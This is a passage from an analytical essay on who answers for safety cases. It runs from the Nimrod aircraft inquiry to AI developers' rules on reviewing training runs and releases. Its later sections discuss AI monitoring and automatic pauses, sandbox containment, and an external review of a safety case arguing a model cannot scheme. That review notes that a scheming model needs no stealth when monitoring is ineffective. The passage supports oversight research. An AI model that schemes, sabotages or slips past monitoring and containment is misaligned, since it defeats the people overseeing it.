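Haddon-Cave criticised all three organisations and ten people by name, five from the ministry, three from BAE and two from QinetiQ. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* quotes his test for criticising someone by name. The person's conduct had to fall below what one could reasonably have expected at the time from someone of that rank and role, and naming them had to be necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest.

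He went through their excuses much as Thompson recommends. He accepted that Walsh should never have had to manage the project with so little guidance, but still criticised him for covering over his mistakes, which inexperience didn't excuse. He rejected Lowe's excuse on the facts, finding him "clearly very much hands-on". He didn't excuse Baber for delegating, because Baber, as leader, had failed to follow procedures he had introduced himself and hadn't taken reasonable care when signing off. At QinetiQ, Martyn Mahy had signed or approved reports without reading them. Colin Blagrove was responsible for stopping the company from signing when it shouldn't.

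An outsider with access to documents and witnesses could therefore distinguish many people's contributions in some detail. He began because 14 people had died, and the work took him almost two years, with a team and the ministry's full support. Nobody did anything comparable in 2004, when it would have taken an afternoon to find out who had read the reports.

The two most senior people Haddon-Cave named are harder to judge. General Sir Sam Cowan set the 20% target, and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger kept to it while British forces were fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. Haddon-Cave thought Cowan should have realised that the cuts could come at the expense of safety and that Pledger should at least have paused. The cuts and reorganisations did distract the project team. A former senior officer told the inquiry, in a passage quoted by Aerossurance, that ambitious officers had once needed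 to master airworthiness but by 2004 had to master their budgets instead. Still, many teams worked under the same target, and neither man decided that anyone should sign a report without reading it.

A campaign site objects to the naming of individuals. Its page *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* argues that the ministry's system for keeping aircraft safe had been failing since the mid-1980s. It says Haddon-Cave wrongly dated the decline from 1998, and so blamed people who had inherited the problem while praising some of those who caused it. It also objects that the people named had no right of reply. A companion page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, traces the policy of making savings at the expense of safety to January 1988 and says internal audits had repeatedly warned about it.

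This is one side's account, but its point about dates deserves attention. An inquiry has to start its history somewhere, and whoever was in post on that date tends to look like the cause. If the site is right, the criticism of Cowan and Pledger is much weaker. The same point is a weaker defence of the people who handled the safety case itself, since a bad system inherited from the 1980s doesn't explain why BAE's managers misled their customer or why QinetiQ's staff signed reports they hadn't opened. Lowe and Pledger evidently put their side to the inquiry before it reported, because the findings address what they said, but they may have had no way to appeal against its conclusions.

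The consequences were uneven. The RAF promoted Baber after the crash, before the report came out. He had to explain himself to a coroner, whom he told that mistakes in the hazard assessment had hidden a "fundamental design flaw", Army Technology reported. RAF investigators opened a case against him and Eagles in December 2009. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011) reported in March 2011 that prosecutors still hadn't decided whether to charge Baber, who had retired that January. Both senior officers had retired before the report came out, and Walsh had left the ministry.

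The organisations apologised. Bob Ainsworth, the Defence Secretary, told Parliament he was sorry for the mistakes. One company accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, in a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published. Such a statement blames the company without identifying anyone who had to explain a decision. The report named ten people, and for most of them being named was probably the main penalty. Bovens would count a ruined reputation as a consequence, but nobody at the handover meetings seems to have expected one.

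### What the ministry changed

In a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave noted that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The most important for accountability were a separate regulator, a new structure of duty holders and a new approach to safety cases.

Under most British safety law the dutyholder is a company, but the armed forces now appoint named individuals as duty holders in the commands that operate the aircraft. Baber ran a team that supported the Nimrod from within an organisation trying to cut its costs, whereas a duty holder in a front-line command is responsible for the crews whose lives depend on the safety case. The duty holder has a stronger reason than Baber had to ask what is in it, and a clear right to ground the aircraft.

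The duty holder also has less technical knowledge than the project team and the manufacturer, so he can end up in the same position as NASA's leaders before *Challenger*. XV230, for example, was destroyed by a zonal hazard, which arises when things that are harmless apart are placed close together. The AAPWG, a working group on ageing military aircraft, expects duty holders to have a strategy for assessing such hazards. But a duty holder may still have to answer for an interface that nobody has studied because, as the group acknowledges, many aircraft entered service before the assessment method was established, and later modifications may have invalidated earlier analyses.

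The Military Aviation Authority, the new regulator, began work in April 2010. Its job was to question safety cases from outside the project team before an accident happened, and the ministry had no such body in 2004. Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own a single safety case for each type of aircraft. That seems a mistake, because a regulator that owns a safety case has to defend it and can't also review it independently.

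He also proposed changes to the safety case itself. Consultants had been producing enormous safety cases, partly to justify their invoices, and some had never seen the aircraft they were writing about. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the process, but seldom whether the argument was good. He wanted short cases written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. A risk case would offer "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable.

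The ministry adopted the substance of Haddon-Cave's recommendations on safety cases more readily than the wording. The Military Aviation Authority's manual for safety-case writers, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod, but the documents are still called safety cases. The defence standard also still asks for a compelling case "that a system is safe", although he had recommended replacing that definition.

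Writing safety cases in-house also carries a risk, because staff can get used to a hazard. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without alarming anybody, and Haddon-Cave called this the "normalisation of deviance", a phrase he took from Vaughan. The maintainers at Kinloss knew more about the leaks than BAE's writers did, but they had also had more time to get used to them. They would have been valuable authors, but somebody from elsewhere would still have needed to ask why leaking fuel near a hot pipe was acceptable.

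It is hard to tell whether the reforms made flying safer. In 2016 a routine inspection of the RAF's six Sentry radar aircraft found serious wiring problems, and the RAF effectively grounded the whole fleet. Someone was evidently willing to stop flying, which is encouraging. But Aerossurance also reports that a 2017 seminar discussed why Sentries still carried a type of insulation that had spread a fatal fire on a Swissair jet in 1998.

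### Whether safety cases invite this

Two years after the report, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the whole method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She later summarised her reasons in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Reviewers who begin by reading the argument pick up the same bias. Judging each argument also takes more expertise than regulators usually have. She thought specific rules based on past accidents would work better unless somebody found a way to counter the bias.

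Leveson also cited the Nimrod in her 2011 testimony to a US Senate committee, which appears on the MIT Energy Initiative's site as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. She described a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments about safety but do little to achieve it, and said Haddon-Cave's report had found that the use of safety cases contributed to the crash. Haddon-Cave did say that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by lulling people into false security, but he also called them invaluable when used properly and recommended that the ministry keep them.

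Defenders of safety cases concede part of Leveson's argument. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write the case only after development ends, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. Hobbs goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), reporting research suggesting that nobody may be able to write a case without it. The usual reply is that authors should record their doubts explicitly and independent reviewers should try to refute the argument. One participant in the mailing-list discussion thought that safety cases increase the need for adversarial review.

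Much of what happened supports Leveson. BAE's task was to demonstrate that the Nimrod was safe, which everybody already believed, and searching old design documents was likely to confirm that belief. Even after a duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, the project team rated a catastrophic hazard as tolerable without an adequate basis.

Yet confirmation bias is a poor explanation for the crucial step. BAE's analysis left at least 40% of the hazards open, and its managers knowingly concealed this when they presented the work as complete. QinetiQ's reviewers hadn't read the argument, so it can't have biased them. An adversarial reviewer who read the reports would easily have found the open hazards.

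The Nimrod case also reflects poorly on Leveson's preferred alternative. All three design flaws date from before 2002, when regulations first required safety cases for military aircraft, and they survived for decades under the earlier arrangements. The safety case failed to find a danger that other methods had also missed. Better rules, such as a ban on fuel couplings beside hot pipes, might have caught it, but rules based on past accidents usually can't be written until an accident has happened.

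In the same mailing-list discussion, Peter Ladkin, a German professor who works on the safety of computer systems, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft on the regulator's behalf don't suffer from the bias "in spades". These engineers work under detailed rules of the kind Leveson favours. Reviewers under prescriptive rules can fail too, as some did at Boeing, though pressure from an employer isn't the same as bias.

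Leveson also said that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson singled this out as a bold statement in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Even if the figures are right, a comparison between industries can't show that safety cases caused the accidents, because governments tend to demand safety cases from industries that are already dangerous.

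The defenders' reply that the Nimrod case was badly made and badly owned is true, but it also has a weakness, because one can say the same about any safety case after the aircraft has crashed. The case did record doubts, since "open" is how an honest engineer marks a hazard she hasn't resolved, and it had an independent reviewer. If those are the corrections for bias, they didn't work for the Nimrod.

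The defence holds only if someone can tell a bad safety case from a good one in advance. For the Nimrod this would have been easy, because in 2004 anybody with the authority to ask could have found out how many hazards were open, which reports QinetiQ had read, and whether anyone at Kinloss had seen the document. A developer could require written answers to similar questions before each sign-off, and refuse to let a team close a serious hazard by reclassifying it without new evidence. These checks would catch neglect and some concealment, but not a mistaken assumption shared by a careful team that had read everything, which is the kind of failure Leveson worries about most.

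Haddon-Cave found faults similar to those in the Nimrod safety case in military safety cases generally. Lord Cullen had heard many of the same complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, including one from a railway inspector who thought it "completely ineffective" to have consultants write safety cases. Neither inquiry counted how many safety cases were sound, so it is unclear whether the Nimrod's was typical or among the worst.

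## Who writes, reviews and approves safety cases under AI developers' rules

AI developers took up safety cases after the Nimrod safety case had failed, so they could learn from it. Researchers published the first detailed proposals for AI safety cases in 2024, and by the end of 2026 several companies had written rules on who reviews the evidence about a model and who decides. These rules are evidence of what the companies intend. They are generally clearer about who may object to a safety case than about who has to defend it.

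### The first proposals

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer making its case to a regulator or other evaluator. The developer divides its system into parts, such as a model and the software that monitors it, and assesses the risk from each. It then assesses the whole system separately, because parts that are safe alone can fail in combination. This second assessment would have exposed the missing joint claim in the three-team run.

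They also suggested that evaluators read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, in which someone argues that the system is dangerous, in effect putting the AI on trial. (Haddon-Cave also used the term "risk case", but as a more modest name for the safety case itself.) A trial has a known advocate for each side and a judge who works for neither, whereas inside a company all three have the same employer. The proposal is mostly about what makes a good argument, so it leaves open which employee defends the safety case and what happens to that person if it is wrong.

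Buhl and colleagues divide the work within a company among writers, reviewers and leadership. They want a developer to be able to explain why it thinks its system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They count training and fine-tuning as development, so the scheme could apply to a training run. But a person has to give that explanation on the company's behalf, and "leadership" might mean one executive or fifteen, whereas under British defence guidance it should be one person.

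Feakins and colleagues, three York researchers including one from the law school, called in 2026 for a rethink of the foundations of AI safety cases. Older safety-critical industries had learned lessons about both arguments and roles. One lesson about roles is the Navy's rule that programme managers present their evidence to people who don't work for them. The early AI proposals borrowed much more from the lessons about arguments than from those about roles.

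### What OpenAI asks for before a training run

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 describe roles in more detail. OpenAI presented them as early practice and called the full safety case an "aspirational north star". As The Indian Express noted, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't determine who approves a model for use inside the company or for release to customers.

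*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI writes and reviews safety cases for training runs. The training team documents its case on alignment, containment and monitoring. Someone then writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving their own assessment of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI also wants internal overseers such as the board's Safety and Security Committee to see the safety case, and auditors to have enough access to verify it. In late September the company was still implementing this process.

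### A dissent that the team has to answer

The commentator thezvi lists these dissents as "pre-mortems" in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). In a pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, team members imagine that their project has failed and write down why. People who would otherwise feel disloyal predicting failure can do so as part of the exercise. Assigning a dissenter also helps because that person can't leave the job to somebody else.

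Someone assigned to disagree may do it less well than someone who actually disagrees. Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more and better solutions when one member sincerely held a minority view than when one member played devil's advocate. If safety reviews work the same way, OpenAI should look for a dissenter who already has doubts about the run.

Her team also matters, but Wallstreetcn's wording doesn't make clear whether she works on the training team or a different one. Someone on the training team would know the run better, but she may report to the leader whose safety case she is criticising, in which case her dissent isn't an independent review. Someone from another team would need time to learn how the sandbox and the monitors work together, and the dangerous flaws may be in that interaction.

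The dissenter's timing could also be better. She starts once the safety case is complete, when its writers have committed themselves to a conclusion, and Tetlock's experiments suggest that people in that position mostly think of more reasons why they were right. She could follow the work from the beginning and record her own estimate of the risk before she reads the team's. That would also guard against the bias Leveson expects in reviewers who read the argument first.

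Even so, a dissent of this kind would have addressed one of the failures before *Challenger*. If the Thiokol engineers' objection had been attached to the documents Moore signed, he would have had it in front of him when he signed. But a dissent does not constrain managers who have read the objection and disagree with it. Someone also has to judge whether the reply is good enough, especially if the training team replies that it accepts the risk, because that may not be the team's decision.

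Staff who disagree have to believe they can safely put their dissent in writing. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time it published the guidelines. The company said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that colleagues might now speak less openly.

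### Several vetoes and a leader who answers

OpenAI holds the senior leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and counts both in their performance reviews. This makes someone responsible for the joint claim, which no one was in the three-team run. The leaders also know they are accountable before drafting starts, and the laboratory experiments found that accountability improves people's thinking when they know about it beforehand.

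The vetoes help in a different way, because a leader who holds one can't claim that the run would have gone ahead without her. But some of the vetoes aren't independent. According to IT之家, the head of research and the research vice president are both among the people who can veto a run and among those who answer for it. When the same person does both for one run, his veto adds almost nothing, since he could have declined to propose the run. The chief scientist presumably also wants the research to succeed. That may leave the head of safety as the only reviewer whose own work doesn't depend on training the model.

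The people at OpenAI who know most about containment may have no veto. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, according to a New York Times report that appeared in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (2026). Press accounts don't list either post among the reviewers, though OpenAI may well let others take part. The US Navy, by contrast, can't certify a submarine until the technical authority agrees. If OpenAI's security chief can only advise, someone less familiar with the sandbox has to notice that his advice is a reason to stop.

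It also matters what happens when a reviewer does nothing. A run that needs recorded approval from every leader waits until they have all signed, but if a run goes ahead unless somebody objects, a leader can let it through without opening the document. OpenAI seems to want both approvals and vetoes, which is the safer combination. Even so, requiring a signature doesn't ensure that the reviewer has read the document, and QinetiQ's staff signed the Nimrod reports without reading them. A reviewer could instead write down which objection in the dissent worried her most and why she thinks the team has answered it, which would be hard to do without reading both the safety case and the dissent.

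OpenAI ties the safety case to the performance reviews of the leaders who run the training, but neither Chinese account mentions a similar consequence for a head of safety who approves a bad safety case. If she blocks a run, the whole company will soon know and she will have to justify the delay, whereas she may never have to explain an approval. This gives her an incentive to approve in doubtful cases, even if she takes safety seriously.

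Her colleague who runs the training does face a review, but perhaps an easy one. His superior can cut his bonus or refuse him a promotion, but may also have wanted the run to start on time. The review presumably also rewards him for delivering a good model, so adding a safety target may change little if the other targets are worth more. It would help if the head of safety or the board's committee wrote the safety part of the review and based it on how he had dealt with objections as well as on whether anything went wrong.

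After a serious incident, OpenAI wants its investigators to keep staff informed, let employees request the original records through set channels, and publish their findings and the resulting changes. If OpenAI does this, the leader of a run has to expect questions from colleagues and outsiders he can't predict, who are harder to please than a manager whose views he knows. This is close to the condition under which people reason most carefully.

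The guidelines largely solve the problem of many hands for defending a safety case, as long as each run has one leader in charge. If a head of research and a vice president share that role, the problem recurs between them. The problem also remains for approving a safety case, because each reviewer could have rejected it but can still say that she relied on the other reviewers and on the leader who answers for the document.

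### When nobody answers an alert

OpenAI also changed what happens when each team waits for another to act. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's August 2026 rule gave three teams 30 minutes to clear an alert or pause the activity. The rule applied to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. When three teams share this duty, each may assume that another is dealing with the alert.

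Under the September guidelines, the monitoring system alerts a person on call, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert within the time limit. If everyone leaves the alert to someone else, the developer now loses only computing time. This is probably the best idea in the guidelines for dealing with diffusion of responsibility, and it works without people having to behave differently.

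Requiring only acknowledgement leaves a gap, because an engineer can acknowledge an alert in seconds without investigating it. The August rule covers that gap, and the two requirements would work well together. One named person would acknowledge the alert and then have 30 minutes to clear it. The developer also has to decide who may restart a paused run. If the on-call engineer can restart it alone, she has more power over the run than the chief scientist had when he approved it.

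OpenAI applies the same approach to the safety case itself. If somebody finds a defeater, meaning a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, the company is supposed to start pausing every affected run, even if several leaders have already approved it. Because the safety case is only as current as the latest search for defeaters, somebody has to keep searching after the run has started.

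### How a veto affects who gets to hold it

A company can tolerate a severe critic as head of safety while she only gives advice, because it can ignore her. Once she can veto its most expensive project, whoever appoints her successor has a strong reason to prefer a milder candidate, who would be less likely to use the veto.

This can happen without bad faith. An executive may sincerely think that a "pragmatic" candidate will do the job better, and a strict reviewer may choose to leave after a year of being the only person who says no. The change would be hard to see from outside because the rules and job titles would stay the same.

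Giving several reviewers a veto can still be worthwhile even if the reviewers appointed are milder. Suppose that milder appointments raise each reviewer's chance of missing an unsafe run from 10% to 30%. If their mistakes are independent, three such reviewers would together let through 2.7% of unsafe runs. Three strict reviewers would let through only 0.1%, but one strict reviewer would let through 10%. The larger danger is that one executive picks all three for the same temperament. They would then tend to miss the same runs, and the combined figure could be as high as 30%.

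A veto can also attract better candidates. Someone who would refuse a powerless post, such as the job of intelligence coordinator without a budget that Thompson describes, may accept one with authority. Dismissing a head of safety just after she has stopped a run is also harder for a company than quietly ignoring her advice, because employees and journalists will notice.

Much therefore depends on how long the appointment lasts and who can end it. The American director of naval reactors has an eight-year term. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that the leadership of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rotated after one year. A company spokesperson said that the rotation balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation makes a chair less likely to get used to a risk, as NASA's managers did with damaged seals. But it also gives the chair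 little time to learn the job, and she may have moved on before anyone discovers what she overlooked.

Thezvi would like more vetoes at more levels, including the board and the technical staff, instead of having them concentrated at one level of management. Directors and engineers are less likely to owe their positions to the same executive, which would make their mistakes less alike. But giving every engineer a veto would be unworkable. If 100 engineers each independently and wrongly objected to 1% of safe runs, they would stop 63% of those runs. It would make more sense to let a certain number of engineers together force a board review.

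### OpenAI's older structure for releases

OpenAI had already written different rules for releasing models. Under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks (OpenAI, 2025), staff compile one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability and, if it has, whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group then makes a recommendation, and "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision. In the first version, from 2023, OpenAI defined its leadership for this purpose as the chief executive or somebody he designates.

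This resembles George Low's board on Apollo, except that Low announced his decisions in front of the people he had overruled. OpenAI instead records the group's reasoning, lets employees request a summary of the results and the recommendation, and promises to publish its own reasoning for major releases. An employee who reads the summary can at least compare the recommendation with the decision.

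OpenAI employees told the New York Times that Sam Altman was not closely involved in security. If he makes the final decision and has to ask his staff why a safeguard is good enough, he would fail the test that British nuclear inspectors apply to their licensees. The advisory group is also instructed to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable advice for an engineer, but it means the reviewers have to consider the schedule, and the *Columbia* investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to be free of that concern.

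The teams that write the reports have changed more than the rules have. OpenAI spread its preparedness work over several teams in 2025, according to Obsolete. The Financial Times later reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, anyone with questions about an old report may first have to find out where its writers now work.

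The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above the company's leadership. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could join the full board in delaying a release over safety concerns. When Delaware's attorney general allowed the company to restructure in October 2025, she said the committee could halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds permitted it. This gives a body outside management a real veto, but as worded it applies to releases, and a model that can break out of a sandbox may do harm long before anyone proposes to release it.

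OpenAI had foreseen this problem in general terms. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" capabilities, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had such a model. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The guidelines on who can veto a training run came out four weeks later.

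By November, OpenAI had written in a blog post that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. It also wrote that its judgements about the combined protections "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group had to assess the safeguards before OpenAI released any model that had reached a dangerous level of capability. The word "may" could mean very little, because a blog post is a poor guide to a company's exact procedures. If it does mean that the review is optional, somebody can decide which judgements the reviewers see, as Reinartz could decide what reached Aldrich before the *Challenger* accident.

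### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy came closer to making one person responsible for the decision. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, after staff had written reports and internal experts had commented on them. The officer was also responsible for carrying out the policy and for telling the board about serious breaches. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, adds that high-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of Anthropic's directors. It also reports that, for models that might pursue goals of their own, Anthropic intended to write an affirmative case identifying the main risks and explaining how the company had reduced them.

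When one officer is named, the board knows whom to question. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He therefore understood the models, but he had to judge research he was helping to lead, much as Linda Ham had to judge the foam while preparing the next launch. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, as its page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) records, and built the new version around regular Risk Reports. The roles described here come from the earlier version.

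Google DeepMind used the term "safety case" in its rules before OpenAI did. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability can become generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. When a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council approve the response plan. This wording leaves unclear which of the three councils decides. A council can also face the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on the premises contradict the majority vote on the conclusion, so it needs a voting rule chosen beforehand.

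| Rules | Who writes | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can stop it | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | Safety case team | Separate review team | Leadership | Leadership | The developer |
| OpenAI, releases, 2025 | Staff who compile the reports | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Leadership; the board and its committee | Leadership |
| OpenAI, training runs, September 2026 | Training team | A dissenter, then senior leaders | The same senior leaders | Each of those leaders; an automatic pause | Senior leaders in charge of the run |
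| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who compile the reports | Internal experts, sometimes outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people | Responsible Scaling Officer, for carrying out the policy |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who develop the safeguards | One or more councils | One or more councils | The same councils | No individual post |

The last column is the vaguest. Of the rules compared here, only OpenAI's rules for training runs, which are also the newest, make someone accountable for a particular safety case. Anthropic's officer was accountable for a policy, which is a broader duty but easier to fulfil, because he could show that everyone had followed the procedure even if the conclusion about a given model was wrong.

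### What outsiders require

Governments have mostly placed duties on companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to describe the internal governance they use to implement it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and tell directors about the reports at least every quarter, so an engineer whose manager has overruled her can reach the board without going through him.

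The European Union asks more about individual roles. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security, from July 2025, contains a commitment to allocate responsibility for serious risks, and it divides that responsibility into four parts. The Code also describes one allocation that regulators will presume to be good enough:

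| Responsibility | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who doesn't run those activities |
| Assurance | Internal or outside auditors, or a similar party |

This is fairly close to how the US Navy certifies submarines. The person who wants the project to succeed must own its risks, and somebody of similar rank, with no stake in the schedule, monitors them. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs also fit this pattern, with the run's leader as owner, the head of safety as monitor and the board's committee as overseer. The chief scientist doesn't fit so easily, because under the Code somebody who leads research couldn't do the monitoring.

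Under the Code, the owners can delegate lower-level responsibilities to the managers beneath them. Done well, this would give every interface an owner, but it could also reproduce the Nimrod team's chain of delegation. A company would avoid repeating that chain if it followed Rickover's view that a person who delegates responsibility still has all of it, and applied that view when something went wrong as well as writing it down.

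OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which describes how the company meets the Californian and European requirements, allocates responsibility mainly to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for European purposes. The holders of several posts, including the head of preparedness, the general counsel and the chief information security officer, may propose changes to the framework. On approval, the framework states only that a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable.

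The published document is a summary, so the full version may well name the executives the Code refers to. The summary also directs readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. In it, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Recording those conditions in advance is very useful because a later inquiry can then establish who knew that they had occurred.

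The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is looser. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI linked the agreements with its four outside assessors to this accord, according to thezvi. The auditor and the board committee could serve as forums, since both can question the company's executives. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the main penalty for breaking it is damage to reputation. That damage will fall on the company as a whole unless the company has already made clear who was responsible for the decision.

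## What has happened at AI developers so far

Developers have had such rules for only a short time, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice. Much of it concerns OpenAI, and most of the people who provide it work there or have just left. The best-documented episode is an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, because both the case and the review are public.

### Six outsiders read a safety case

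In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published an argument that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer doesn't want. They argued that to do severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation. They used tests to argue that Gemini didn't have both.

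*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how a team led by the safety engineer Stephen Barrett set out to show that DeepMind's argument failed. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case.

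Each member first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would simply adopt a colleague's opinion. The team then divided the work by expertise. Two members each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and criticised the other's list. Others weighed the test results or worked out how a model inside Google could cause harm. The team also wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that the safety case didn't justify deploying the model.

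The laboratory experiments on hidden profiles give good reasons for reviewers to read alone before discussing a case, and doing so seems to have helped here. Together, the reviewers' first notes already contained many of the problems that the team later described in detail. When the reviewers went back to those notes at the end, they also found four significant doubts that nobody had followed up, which they might otherwise never have noticed. Two of these concerned the interface between the model and the people watching it. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. The other was that the safety case was presented as resting on what the model couldn't do, yet also relied on human oversight. The reviewers say they might have developed these points with more time.

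The reviewers found many gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case. It didn't define severe harm, so they had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Its writers acknowledged some defeaters but neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable, so the reviewers could only assume that somebody had accepted it.

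The reviewers also disputed the case's assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't do severe harm, and that an AI would therefore need exceptional stealth to do it. They cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers although nobody was hiding anything, and a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike example is enough to put the assumption in doubt. People who know how ordinary software fails could easily supply that example, which is a good argument for having several disciplines in a review team.

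Barrett's team worked almost entirely from published documents. Google DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but had little other contact with the team. The company's internal work may therefore have covered some of what was missing from the published case. The reviewers' view that their method worked should also be discounted somewhat, since one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to invent it.

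The most important gap for accountability was that the reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only research. Between them, they listed fourteen reasons Google DeepMind might have had for publishing it, from supporting the decision to heading off regulation. Either the company relied on the case, and somebody accepted an argument with these gaps, or the real grounds for the decision are in some other document. An outsider who wanted an explanation wouldn't know which argument to ask about or whom to ask.

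The review also came too late to affect the decision, appearing nearly a year after the safety case. The case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, and a three-month review would use up most of that time. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether outsiders could work faster or would have to start earlier in a model's development.

They recommend that the organisation itself be the author of its safety case and take responsibility for it, within a culture that doesn't blame people for raising problems. Supporters of an accountable owner would object that an organisation can't be questioned in person. The two ideas are compatible if the company protects engineers who report a flaw and still requires one person to explain why the run went ahead.

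### Reviews that need the developer's permission

METR, which independently evaluates AI models, has worked more closely with developers. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model will secretly undermine the people using it. In March 2026 it reviewed a second report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Barrett's team described METR's reviews as the closest work to its own, and said one of the main differences was its own limited contact with the developer.

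Reviewers who have direct contact with developers can see material that no published paper contains. For a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The exercise assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The statement doesn't reveal what was removed, but METR's reputation would suffer if it turned out to be false.

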